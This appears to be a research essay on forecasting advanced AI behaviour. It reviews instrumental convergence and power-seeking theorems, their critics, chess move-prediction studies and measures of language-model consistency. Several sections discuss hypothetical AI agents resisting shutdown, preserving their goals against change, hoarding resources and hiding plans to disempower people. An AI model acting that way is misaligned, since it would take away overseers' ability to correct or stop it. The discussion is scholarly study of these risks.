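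Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that the argument applies only to certainty. People often predict their own decisions with high probability. For example, someone can be fairly sure, without thinking it over, that they won't have ice cream for dinner. Similarly, the friend driving to the airport can be as confident of arriving as the passenger before either has thought about the route. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that when the stakes are this high, a probable forecast needs a proven margin of error, and they know of no reliable way to get one for generally intelligent systems.

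They are less convinced by an argument that Alfonseca and colleagues published in 2021. No program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, so no program can determine, for every possible AI, whether it is safe. By the same reasoning, no general test can identify every program that works as a calculator, yet people still build reliable calculators. A forecaster only needs a method that works for the system in question.

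Arbital rejects the idea that we can know nothing about agents smarter than ourselves. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its moves, but they knew it would try to win because they had built it to look for winning moves. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that nobody writes goals into the most promising AI systems in this way. These systems learn from training, and we can't be sure what they have learned. Their example is a robot that has learned to find a red square in a maze. Its trainers may think it wants to solve mazes, but when they let it out and it gets hold of some red paint, it starts painting the ground red.

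## Subgoals shared by agents with different goals

The trainers of the maze robot could not predict what it would do outside because they were wrong about its goal. But a forecaster can sometimes predict what an agent will do without knowing its goal. For example, we can predict that a stranger will file a tax return, because failing to file causes trouble that would interfere with almost any goal. Bostrom (2012), who gives this example in *The Superintelligent Will*, claims that agents with many different final goals would pursue some of the same subgoals. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis.

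The same reasoning can apply to things an agent has built. Arbital suggests that if we found an alien machine full of superconducting cables, we could guess that the cables were there to carry power efficiently, even if we didn't know what the power was for.

Bostrom thought this kind of prediction becomes more useful as agents become more intelligent, because an intelligent agent is more likely to notice what would help it. For example, an agent won't try to stop people switching it off unless it knows that it has an off switch and that being switched off would make it less likely to achieve its goal.

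### Survival and resources

The computer scientist Omohundro (2007) gave an early list of shared subgoals in *The Basic AI Drives*. He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, make their goals explicit and behave like rational economic agents. They would also protect their goals from change and themselves from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently. He expected these tendencies "unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom's list has five items: surviving, keeping one's final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring more resources.

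An agent with a goal for the future can usually do more to achieve it by surviving, so it has a reason to survive even if it doesn't value its own life. This reason is weaker for a program that can leave an exact copy of itself running. Bostrom thought such agents would care more about preserving their goals than about preserving any particular body.

Resources are useful because an agent with good enough technology can use matter and energy for almost any purpose. Even a modest goal may not limit how much it wants. Bostrom imagined an agent that has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use extra resources to keep checking that there really are 32. Each check adds less than the last, but the agent will continue if checking has no downside and it has no better use for the resources. He accepted that an agent may not seek more resources if they are hard to get, and that one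 that arrives after its rivals have taken everything may get nothing.

Bostrom did not think any of this makes an agent's behaviour easy to predict. We might correctly expect a very intelligent agent to seek resources and still be astonished by how it gets them.

### Counting end states

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) puts part of this argument in mathematical form. In a simple example, an agent that can't turn back reaches a fork in a path. The left branch leads only to end state A. The right branch leads to a second junction, from which the agent can reach B, C or D. The forecaster knows the map but not which end state the agent likes best.

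There are 24 ways to rank four end states, and A comes first in six of them. If every ranking is equally likely, the best end state is on the right three times in four. Another way to see this is to start with utilities that make A the best and swap A's utility with each of the others in turn:

| | A (left) | B (right) | C (right) | D (right) | Best branch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original utilities | 10 | 5 | 2 | 0 | Left |
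| Swap A and B | 5 | 10 | 2 | 0 | Right |
| Swap A and C | 2 | 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| Swap A and D | 0 | 5 | 2 | 10 | Right |

Every ranking that sends the agent left has three partners that send it right.

The forecaster can therefore give 75% to a right turn, but only 25% to each end state. If there were 99 end states on the right instead of three, a right turn would be 99% likely and each end state 1% likely. The entropy of the first turn would fall from 0.81 bits to 0.08, while the entropy of the end state would rise from 2 bits to 6.64. The first turn is easier to predict than the end state here, whereas in the chess examples the result was easier to predict than the moves.

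The theorem covers more complicated maps, including ones with loops, provided the options on one side contain a copy of the options on the other. That is, relabelling the states on the smaller side must turn its options into part of the larger side's. Then, for any assignment of rewards to states, at least as many rearrangements of those rewards make the larger side optimal as make the smaller side optimal.

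In one Pac-Man position, going left gets the player killed by a ghost, after which nothing more can happen, while going right keeps thousands of possible futures open. Turner and colleagues showed that, for an agent that maximises its average reward over the long run, most ways of rearranging the rewards among the game's states favour staying alive, even though most of these rearrangements look nothing like the game's real scoring. They likewise showed that most rearrangements favour avoiding shutdown for an agent that people can shut down, if shutdown is a single state with no way out. They also conjectured, but did not prove, that such agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

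To turn the count into a forecast, we have to assume that the agent is equally likely to have any of the rearranged goals. This assumption isn't part of the theorem. Turner and colleagues noted that some arrangements may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to choose good rewards.

### Agents that do not choose perfectly

The first theorem was about agents that always choose optimally. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaced optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. An agent is retargetable if changing its settings, such as the rewards it receives, can redirect it from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger. An agent that turns left whatever its settings is not retargetable.

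The earlier theorem guaranteed only that at least as many settings send the agent right as left. Turner and Tadepalli also proved a stronger result. If each setting that sends the agent left has n partners of its own that send it right, then at least n times as many settings send it right as left, which at the fork means at least three times as many.

Even an agent that picked one of the four end states at random and went there would turn right three times in four. It only needs to be able to reach the state it picks. An agent that tossed a coin at each junction would turn right only half the time. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a random destination and turning the steering wheel at random.

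One way capability could make an agent more predictable to someone who doesn't know its goal is by making the agent easier to redirect. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player starts in a room with a key and has to leave to find most of the treasure. A learning program called DQN never got good enough to leave the first room, so changing the value of the treasures couldn't make it go elsewhere. A program that can explore the next three rooms can also reach a sword, and it will stay in the first room or leave depending on whether the key or the sword is worth more. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods generally produce agents that are easier to redirect and will therefore show shared tendencies more strongly.

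### If goals were random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asked which items on Bostrom's list we could predict if we knew nothing about an agent's desires. Gallow imagined a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and worked out what she would be likely to choose. She is equally likely to prefer either of any two single actions. When she has more options or makes a series of choices, she is biased in three ways.

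Sia is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance. If an action could lead to many different worlds, the ones she likes and the ones she dislikes tend to cancel out, so the action is seldom the best or the worst available.

She is also more likely to keep her desires than to change them, at least in many simple cases. Suppose she will later choose between prizes a and b, but can first change her desires so that she is sure to choose a. If she keeps her desires, she can choose whichever prize she prefers, while changing them leaves only one possible outcome, getting a with new desires. If each of the three outcomes (a with her present desires, b with her present desires, and a with new desires) is equally likely to be the one she likes best, she has a two-in-three chance of keeping her desires.

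The third bias is towards actions that allow more choices later, as at the fork. This differs from wanting to survive. Gallow describes a game in which Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which she gets the same choice again if she survives. If she chooses a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, she is much more likely to begin with roulette, because most possible plans do.

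Gallow found no general bias towards survival, greater intelligence, better technology or more resources. Even where there is a bias, the favoured outcome may still be unlikely. For example, people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but neither answer is likely.

If goals really were random, Gallow's argument would defeat most of Bostrom's predictions, though not the prediction that agents tend to keep their goals. But Gallow's random desires can concern anything, including how the agent spends its time. Sia might want to calculate digits of pi and hate interrupting the work to build a faster computer. People who build machines or run firms mostly want results, such as delivered parcels, and a forecaster who knows this can expect more agents to want resources than if goals were random. Gallow also set aside the possibility that training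 an AI for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task. Both replies seem to me reasonable grounds for prediction, but they rely on knowing something about the goal.

### What the theorems leave out

The philosopher David Thorstad has raised several objections to using the theorems as forecasts. One, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), is about how we count states. Suppose we replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and in which it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem favours going there. Either most agents really would go, in which case their designers have an easy way to make them harmless, or they would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike, in which case the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

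The fork has the same problem. If we describe end state A as five states that differ only in the colour of a lamp, the left branch has five of the eight end states, so a forecaster who counts end states would now predict a left turn. The lamps should change the forecast only if the agent might care about them. Prediction is still possible, but the forecaster has to count only the differences that matter to that kind of agent.

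Thorstad also doubts that an agent could easily have had the rearranged goals. Someone who helps an old lady across the street might value helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those values would describe a robber, but that doesn't show the person nearly became one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more rearrangements that favour crime without making crime more likely. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) adds that we want to know how agents will behave when people have used some judgement in building them. These objections undermine the 75% figure, though a forecaster with evidence about how training shapes goals could replace it with a better one.

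A further objection is that an agent may not pursue everything that would be useful to it. Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, and he hopes to be paid every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. A forecaster could correctly predict that he would seek money, but would need to know much more about him to predict how he would seek it and what he would give up for it. Thorstad mainly disputes the claim that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower humanity, which is a prediction about how strongly they would pursue power as well as whether they would pursue it.

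Some people reply that a superintelligent agent could acquire resources so easily that it would hardly have to give anything up. Gallow answers that a drawback is just something the agent doesn't want, so we can't know that the drawbacks would be small unless we know what the agent wants.

### Whether rational agents keep their goals

Gallow's analysis supports Bostrom's claim that agents tend to preserve their goals, but *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require them to. Someone who wants to run a marathon and knows she has to train for it is irrational if she keeps the goal and doesn't train. If she gives up the marathon, she no longer has a goal that requires training. Southan and colleagues conclude that abandoning a goal doesn't by itself violate the requirement to take the means to one's goals.

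Their argument fits a common view of what rationality demands. Way argues in *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason* that rationality requires us either to intend the necessary means to an end or to stop intending the end. The runner can satisfy this requirement by training or by giving up the goal.

But a forecaster wants to know what she will do, as well as what rationality permits. Suppose somebody offers her a pill that will remove her wish to run next month. When she decides whether to take it, she still wants to finish the marathon, and the pill would make that less likely. If she judges her options by their effect on the marathon, we can expect her to refuse. The timing argument seems stronger against the idea that she must guard against simply losing interest. It therefore weakens the prediction, because we need to know that an agent judges possible futures by its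 present goals, as well as that it is rational.

Even an agent that tries to preserve its goals may sometimes change them. Bostrom gives the example of an agent whose potential partners can see what it wants. Such an agent might get better deals if it came to value promise-keeping for its own sake.

### Evidence from trained systems

Thorstad ran a small test on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model that he described as far from the best. He asked it to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. He then asked whether it would infect every living person with tumours to speed up the research, a plan from a story by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The model answered no, because its goal would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm.

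A forecaster reasoning only from the stated aim might have expected a different answer. Thorstad takes the reply as evidence that language models understand instructions too well to pursue one aim at any cost. But his questions were informal, so they don't show how often models would accept or reject such plans. He also named the harmful plan himself, which made it easy to reject. And a model with a task to finish may not do what it said it would. Thorstad notes that a system that wanted to disempower people would have good reason not to tell them.

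Thorstad also discusses an experiment that recorded behaviour instead of answers, using a much simpler program. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys. When they put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. Anyone who knew that chests need keys could have predicted that the agent would collect some, but not that it would keep collecting them once it had more than it could use. Thorstad doubts that a language model would make the same mistake. When he asked GPT-4o, its answer called hoarding keys counterproductive.

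## Chess players and how often their moves can be predicted

Chess offers a much larger record of behaviour than Thorstad's questions to GPT-4o. Lichess, an online chess site, publishes every move of millions of games, along with ratings that show how capable the players are. Nearly all the players also have the same goal. If greater capability makes moves easier to predict, we should see it in these games.

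Researchers have measured how predictable chess players' moves are in two ways, with different results. The first is to run a strong chess engine on positions from real games and count how often the player made the engine's first choice. In effect, this tests how well moves can be predicted by assuming that players are rational and using an engine to find the best move.

The second measure replaces the engine with a model trained on human games, which, unlike the engine, can predict mistakes. The model takes a position, usually along with the players' ratings, and gives every legal move a probability. Its move-matching accuracy is the share of positions in which the player made the move the model gave the highest probability.

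Most studies leave out the opening, where players may be repeating moves from memory. *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) excludes each side's first five moves, as well as moves by players with less than 30 seconds left, who may move almost at random. Top players often know the first 15 or 20 moves of an opening, so some memorised moves probably remain in the data.

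### Agreement with the engine

*Intrinsic Chess Ratings* (Regan and Haworth, 2011) used the engine Rybka 3 to analyze slow tournament games from 2006 to 2009 between players with nearly equal ratings. It excluded the first eight turns, repeated positions, and positions in which one side was more than three pawns ahead. Players rated 1600 chose the engine's top-ranked move 42.9% of the time, compared with 48.3% for players rated 2200, the usual threshold for a master, and 56.3% for players rated 2700, who are among the best in the world.

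A player with a lead of 1,100 rating points wins almost every game, yet that lead adds only 13 percentage points of agreement. Some of the remaining disagreements aren't mistakes, because a position can have several equally good moves. Regan and Haworth's model of how players choose moves provides another possible explanation.

The model turns the engine's evaluations into a probability for each move. Engines measure advantage in pawns, so a move might be 0.1 pawns worse than the best one. Players care less about such differences when one side is far ahead, so the model shrinks them in those positions. If the best move keeps the game level, a move that loses x pawns has a scaled loss of δ = ln(1 + x). The model then computes

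y = exp(−(δ/s)^c)

and gives the move a probability of p₀^(1/y), where p₀ is the probability of the best move. It sets p₀ so that all the probabilities add up to one.

The two parameters describe the player. Regan and Haworth call s sensitivity, although a smaller s means that the player is better at noticing small differences. They call c consistency, and a player with a higher c makes fewer serious errors. Their fitted values were s = 0.168 and c = 0.436 for players rated 1600, and s = 0.080 and c = 0.513 for players rated 2700. In a level position with only three legal moves, these values give:

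| Player's rating | Best move | 0.1 pawns worse | 1 pawn worse | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1600 | 61% | 34% | 4% | 1.16 bits |
| 2700 | 68% | 32% | 0.04% | 0.91 bits |

The stronger player makes the serious mistake about a hundredth as often as the weaker player, but makes the small mistake almost as often. The logit model showed the same pattern.

The model fits the data well on average. It predicts that players rated 2700 will agree with the engine on 56.2% of moves, and the actual figure is 56.3%. Regan and Biswas later used it in *Psychometric Modeling of Decision Making Via Game Play* to infer players' ratings from their moves in world championship matches between 1972 and 2012. The inferred ratings averaged 2739 and the official ratings averaged 2741, but for a single player in a single match, the two could differ by more than 200 points.

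Since the model uses only the final evaluations, it treats any two moves that lose the same amount as equally tempting. Real players fall for some bad moves more easily than others, and some good moves are hard to see. Biswas and Regan, in *Quantifying Depth and Complexity of Thinking and Knowledge*, measured this using Stockfish, another strong engine. They recorded its evaluations at search depths from 1 to 19, where each extra unit of depth looks ahead by one more move by one side. They gave a best move a high "swing" if it looked poor in shallow searches and its value emerged only in deeper ones, as often happens with a sacrifice. The table shows how often players found the best move:

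| Players | Swing below 1 | Swing 1 to 2 | Swing 4 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated 2700, slow games | 72% | 45% | 29% |
| Rated 2200, slow games | 62% | 35% | 21% |
| 2013 World Blitz Championship | 60% | 32% | 18% |

Players rated 2700 found the best move about 70% of the time when its value was stable, but only about 30% of the time when it emerged late. The kind of position made more difference than 500 rating points. Time mattered too. Blitz players with an average rating of 2611, who had only three minutes per game plus two seconds per move, agreed with the engine less often than players rated 2200 who had at least 90 minutes.

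A deeper search doesn't always give a better forecast of a player's move. *Depth of Satisficing* (Regan, 2015) describes a capture by Vladimir Kramnik that lost a game to Viswanathan Anand in their 2008 world championship match. Stockfish rated the capture well at depths 9 to 14 and found Anand's winning reply only at depth 15. A forecaster who stopped at depth 14 could have predicted Kramnik's mistake, while one who searched further would have expected him to avoid it. In more than a million moves from games played between 2010 and 2014, Regan and Biswas found that stronger players' mistakes generally took deeper searches to expose.

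### Models trained on human games

Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, tested engines and models of human play on the same positions. Maia-2 is a neural network that predicts human moves from the position and both players' ratings. Its predecessor, Maia, was a set of separate models, each trained on games by players near one rating. The test used rapid games from Lichess and divided players into three groups: "skilled" (up to 1600), "advanced" (1600 to 2000) and "master" (above 2000). The table shows how often each forecaster's first choice was the move the player made:

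| Forecaster | Skilled | Advanced | Master |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 3 | 36.2% | 38.3% | 40.7% |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 36.9% | 39.8% | 44.6% |
| Maia trained on players near 1100 | 51.5% | 49.1% | 45.9% |
| Maia trained on players near 1900 | 48.5% | 52.3% | 53.2% |
| Maia-2 | 51.7% | 54.2% | 53.9% |

At depth 15, Stockfish matched the masters' moves almost eight percentage points more often than the skilled players' moves. Maia-2's accuracy was only about two points higher for the masters, so its lead over Stockfish shrank from 15 points to nine.

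This is probably because many weak players make the same mistakes. Maia-2 has learned to predict these mistakes, like the teacher in the subtraction example, so its accuracy improves less than Stockfish's when players stop making them.

Of the two older Maia models, the one trained on weak players predicted moves less accurately as the players' skill increased, while the one trained on stronger players predicted them more accurately. A forecaster who had mostly watched beginners might therefore think that capable players are harder to predict.

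Tarun Kumar S (2026), in *Otter*, found a clearer rise with skill. Otter sees the position and the players' ratings, but also the last 20 moves and the time on the clock. Tarun Kumar S tested it on 100,000 positions from each of 11 rating brackets, again using rapid games from Lichess, and also tested a version that saw only the position and ratings. Five of the brackets show the pattern:

| Player's rating | Position and ratings only | With earlier moves and clock | Move among Otter's top five |
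|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1100 | 42.3% | 49.5% | 86.1% |
| 1100–1199 | 45.6% | 53.5% | 89.7% |
| 1500–1599 | 47.6% | 55.4% | 91.0% |
| 1900–1999 | 49.7% | 57.4% | 92.9% |
| 2000 and above | 49.4% | 56.8% | 92.5% |

About half of the rise occurs between the two lowest brackets. Tang and colleagues put everyone rated up to 1600 in one group, which may partly explain why they found a smaller change. Tarun Kumar S attributes the slight fall in the top bracket to its variety of players, from club players to titled ones.

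Earlier moves and clock times together added between seven and eight percentage points in every bracket. Some of what looks like chance in a player's choice therefore reflects what the forecaster doesn't know. For example, a move that seems arbitrary on its own may continue a plan the player began several moves earlier.

Otter predicted openings less accurately than later play, matching 52.5% of moves in the opening, 55.8% in the middlegame and 62.5% in the endgame. This may be because different players memorize different openings. Access to earlier moves and the clock helped especially in each side's first five moves, where it raised accuracy from 39.5% to 52.1%.

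Otter is worse at predicting serious blunders. Each particular blunder is rare, so a model that picks the most common move will usually pick a more sensible one.

Siu and Istead (2026), in *UniMaia*, also found that moves are generally predicted more accurately when both players have higher ratings. Their model, UniMaia, adapts a chess network to follow written descriptions, such as a player's strength or preferred opening. In Lichess blitz games, which are faster than rapid ones, the model's first choice was right more often when the players were stronger, and it tended to give a higher probability to the move they made.

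### Predicting the strongest players

The trend may not hold for the strongest players. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents a model called Maia-3, which correctly predicted 57.1% of moves in a test set of nearly 900,000 blitz positions, compared with 52.0% for Maia-2. To compare skill levels, Monroe and colleagues added more games by very weak and very strong players. Accuracy seemed to level off at around 50% for players of low and middling strength, and it fell for players rated above 2600.

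Monroe and colleagues think that weak and strong players are hard to predict for different reasons. Weak players' moves are simple but inconsistent, so even a perfect model would often be wrong. Strong players are more consistent, but a model needs more chess knowledge to predict them. In support of this explanation, making Maia-3 larger improved its predictions of strong play several times as much as its predictions of weak play. Including earlier positions helped most with weak players, perhaps because those positions reveal something about the person playing, although Otter's gain from earlier moves was about the same at every level. Monroe and colleagues leave open whether the strongest players really are less predictable or whether a better model would predict them more accurately.

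Results from Allie, a model that Zhang and colleagues trained on 91 million human blitz games, suggest that moves are hard to predict partly because players calculate ahead. The basic version predicts a move without searching through possible continuations. Another version does search, and searches more in positions where it predicts a person would think longer. Search raised overall accuracy only from 55.7% to 55.9%, but it improved predictions for players rated 2300 and above. Strong players look ahead, so a model without search will miss some of their moves.

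Without search, Allie can also act as a real RandomBlue, the imaginary program that picks moves at random according to a forecaster's probabilities. Zhang and colleagues had it play people on Lichess this way, using its predictions for players of its opponent's strength. It played about as well as opponents rated below 2100. Against players rated above 2400 it scored only 11%, the expected score for a player about 360 points weaker. The version with search played about as well as its opponents even when they were rated 2500. It predicted almost the same share of moves overall, so a small difference in accuracy can go with a large difference in playing strength.

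A forecaster who understands less chess than an expert may find the expert especially hard to predict. In *Predicting Human Chess Moves*, Zhong, Huang and Greenberg (2025) used simple models that were given only the last four moves, without the position or the rules. Accuracy was notably low for players rated 1000 or below and for those rated 2250 or above. Zhong and colleagues suggest that novices often move erratically and experts depart from common patterns. The models could learn which moves often follow one another, but not an expert's reasons for choosing a different move.

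### Fast games and different positions

The models of human play were trained mainly on fast online games, because those are available in large numbers. The results may not hold for a grandmaster with two hours to think. More time should bring the player closer to the best move, which would help a forecaster with a strong engine. But it could also lead the player to good moves that a model trained on blitz games wouldn't predict.

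Siu and Istead tested several models on 25,000 positions from tournament games played in person and 25,000 from Lichess. Allie, which is trained to imitate people, matched 55.7% of the moves played in person and 53.9% of those on Lichess. A network trained to play well matched 47.7% and 39.2%. Slower, in-person games may therefore be at least as predictable as online ones. But the tournament players were probably stronger on average, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of time from that of skill.

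Stronger players also reach different positions. If an opponent leaves a queen undefended, most players will take it, so the move is easy to predict. Such blunders are rarer in games between masters. Masters could therefore be more predictable than weaker players in any given position and still look no more predictable over whole games.

Regan and Biswas dealt with part of this problem for agreement with the engine by applying their fitted model to one fixed set of positions. The expected loss per move fell from 0.092 scaled pawns for players rated 2200 to 0.056 for those rated 2700. Biswas and Regan's figures also show that stronger players did better among moves with similar swing. Researchers could do the same for models like Maia-3 by showing the same positions to players of every level and comparing how well the model predicts their choices.

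Data on the best players is scarce. The blitz test set in which Maia-3 matched 57.1% of moves has only 205 positions from games rated above 2850, so the margin of error is more than seven percentage points. Monroe and colleagues added extra games, which reduces this problem for testing, but the model still had far fewer games by top players to learn from. This shortage may partly explain the fall in accuracy above 2600.

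## Whether more capable language models act more consistently and more alike

A chess database usually contains only one move by a given player in a given position, but a forecaster can ask a language model the same question a hundred times and see how often the answer changes. The forecaster can also ask dozens of models and see whether they agree. A model's earlier answers are a good guide to its later ones if it repeats itself, and a forecaster can predict one model by running another if the two tend to agree.

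### Varying answers to the same question

Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may answer the same question differently each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, generally put each question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how far its individual answers stray from that average. A model that always picks the same wrong option has bias but no variance. Hägele and colleagues asked what share of the error comes from variance.

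They used multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, programming tasks from real software projects, and questions about AI safety. They also trained small models to imitate each step of a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function.

Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where models wrote out longer reasoning before answering. Harder questions tend to take more reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate as the short ones, but more of their error came from variance. Instructing a model to reason for longer did not increase variance's share of the error, and for most models slightly reduced it.

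The effect of model size depended on difficulty. In Qwen3, a family of models that differ mainly in size, the share of error due to variance fell on easy questions as the models grew. On the hardest questions it tended to rise, though this trend was noisy. In the imitation task, bias fell faster than variance as models grew.

Variance's share of the error doesn't measure how large the error is, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that larger models are harder to predict on hard questions. RobertM points out in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that a model could score as very incoherent even when its bias and variance are both tiny. A broken model that always gives the same answer would score as perfectly coherent.

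Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, show that the share can rise even when a model changes its answer less often. For multiple-choice questions, it is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual one, divided by the number of wrong answers. Take two imaginary models that answer 100 questions ten times each:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
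|---|---|---|
| Questions it always gets right | 60 | 94 |
| Questions on which it always gives the same wrong answer | 30 | 1 |
| Questions it gets right seven times in ten | 10 | 5 |
| Variance's share of the error | 9% | 60% |
| Accuracy of a forecaster who expects its usual answer | 97% | 98.5% |

The stronger model is easier to predict, but a much larger share of its error comes from variance because it no longer makes most of the consistent mistakes that the weaker model makes.

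Graham and colleagues therefore measured consistency in other ways, such as how often two answers to the same question differ and the entropy of the answers. In each of three model families, the largest model varied less than the smallest, even on the hardest fifth of the general-knowledge questions. This undermines the finding about size, at least for a forecaster. They did not retest the finding about length of reasoning, so their results don't affect it. The difference between long and short attempts is also harder to attribute to accuracy, which was about the same for both.

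In a separate test, Graham and colleagues asked 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic 175 clear questions, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. They asked each question 20 times, and another model sorted the answers into incompatible positions. Depending on the model, all 20 answers took the same position on 71% to 94% of the questions. Graham and colleagues chose questions on which a sensible agent would have little excuse for contradicting itself, so the models may be less consistent on other questions.

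Consistency also depends on training. Graham and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4.1 trained on answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography. It solved school maths problems as well as the original, but contradicted itself far more often. When asked who it was, it often answered as Hitler, and it was just as likely to name Hitler when a user asked "Who am I?"

### Choices that fit a single ranking

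Repetition helps only with questions the forecaster has already asked. To predict the answer to a new question, the forecaster needs some pattern that connects the model's answers, such as a stable ranking of outcomes.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such rankings in 23 models. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and made each model choose between pairs of them. They then gave each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ. The probability that the model prefers x to y is

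P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. As in the logit model, a larger difference in utility makes the choice more certain.

The fitted utilities predicted larger models' choices more accurately than smaller models' choices, including choices that Mazeika and colleagues had not used for fitting. Larger models also had fewer circular preferences, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. An agent choosing at random would have circular preferences in a quarter of sets of three outcomes, but the rate for the largest models was below 1%. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

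Newer models show the same pattern. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted preference rankings for seven of them and correctly predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fitting. But the models did not do better work on real tasks when this would bring about an outcome they preferred. So rankings that predict how a model chooses between two listed options may not predict what it does while working on a task.

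Another problem is that Mazeika and colleagues did not let models say that they had no preference. According to Graham and colleagues, when Ariba Khan and others added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that when 24 models could say that the options were equal or that it depended, they stated no clear preference in at least 48% of cases, and some never stated one.

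A model that has to choose anyway may go by the order of the options. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), models picked the same position even after the options were swapped in 14% of choices between a safer investment and a riskier one with a higher return. This rose to 42% when the fitted utilities of the two options were equal. Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders, which makes such a model look undecided. A forecaster who knows the order could predict many of these choices without knowing the model's preferences.

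Graham and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Elena Ajayi and others took an option a model had chosen and added more of what had made it attractive. A model with a stable ranking should still choose the improved option, but models at every level of capability often did not. I think this is the most serious criticism for a forecaster, because the ranking can fail to predict a model's choice even on a new question very similar to the old ones.

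### Agreement beyond being right

Capable models agree partly because they are often right. Two models that each answer 90% of questions correctly, with unrelated mistakes, are both right 81% of the time. If each is right only half the time, both are right 25% of the time. To find out whether models are alike in other ways, we have to subtract the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce.

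Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, do this with the formula

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For two models with accuracies p₁ and p₂ and questions with n options, chance agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(n − 1). The second term covers cases in which both models happen to pick the same wrong option. When κ is 0, the models agree as often as unrelated models of the same accuracy would, and when it is 1, they always agree. Suppose two models agree on 90% of questions with four options. If each is right half the time, κ is 0.85, but if each is right 90% of the time, it is only 0.46. (The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to each option.)

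Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. The mistakes of more accurate models were more alike. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong:

| Source of the answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected if they guessed |
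|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often on their mistakes, even after controlling for which company had made them. Accuracy mattered more than a shared maker on HELM, but a shared maker or architecture mattered more than accuracy on HuggingFace.

Results from 2026 mostly confirm that models share mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge the same roughly 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 of them, whereas independent mistakes would have produced fewer than one such case. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 15 leading models all failed on about 3% of questions. A forecast based on the average correlation between pairs of models would have been at most 0.5%.

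One exception is *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which compared models on 62 tasks. The error patterns of the two best performers, Claude and Gemini, were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.12, while those of the weaker models had an average correlation of 0.90. With only 62 tasks and one pair of top models, this result doesn't overturn the larger studies, but it shows that similarity doesn't always keep rising with performance.

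### Questions with no right answer

Models can also give similar answers when many different answers would be good. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to 100 open-ended requests. They turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and compared the lists, with scores close to 1 for answers with similar meanings. The average similarity among a single model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Most answers to a request for a metaphor about time compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver.

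Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute some of this. Jiang and colleagues compared their pairs only with answers to unrelated requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2. But any two answers to the same request share a topic and often a format. Schaeffer and colleagues found that even when two such answers expressed different ideas, they scored above 0.8 in 20% to 32% of cases. The original pairs scored that high two or three times as often, so a shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity. Nobody has measured how similar people's answers would be.

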